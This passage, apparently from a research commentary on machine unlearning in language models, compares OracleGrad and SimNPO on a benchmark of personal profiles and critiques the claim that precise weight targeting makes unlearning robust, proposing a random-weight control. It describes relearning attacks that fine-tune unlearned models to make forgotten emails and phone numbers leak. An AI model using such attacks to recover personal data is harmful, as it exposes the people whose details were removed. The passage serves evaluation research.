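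Layer size cannot inflate this score because the assigned weights make up the same share of every eligible matrix. A method that changed all of one layer and nothing else would still score about 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, scored 0.515. OracleGrad, which was given the correct weights, scored 0.915.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on personal details outside the forget and retain sets. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked in 200 attempts. OracleGrad led to the fewest leaked email addresses in both models, followed by SimNPO. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the two methods were equally resistant to relearning.

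Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad, which uses gradient difference and can change only 15% of the eligible weights, differs from SimNPO in its training objective, the number of weights it changes, and where those weights are. Any of these differences could explain OracleGrad's advantage, and the comparison does not include a run confined to a random 15% of the eligible weights.

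This may explain the apparent conflict with Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who included the random control but measured forgetting and retention without a relearning attack. An experiment could combine the two designs. It would apply gradient difference to a random 15% of LACUNA's eligible weights outside the forget mask, with the same number in each matrix, and stop at the same forgetting and retention scores as OracleGrad. If the forgotten profiles then leaked more often, that would support precise targeting.
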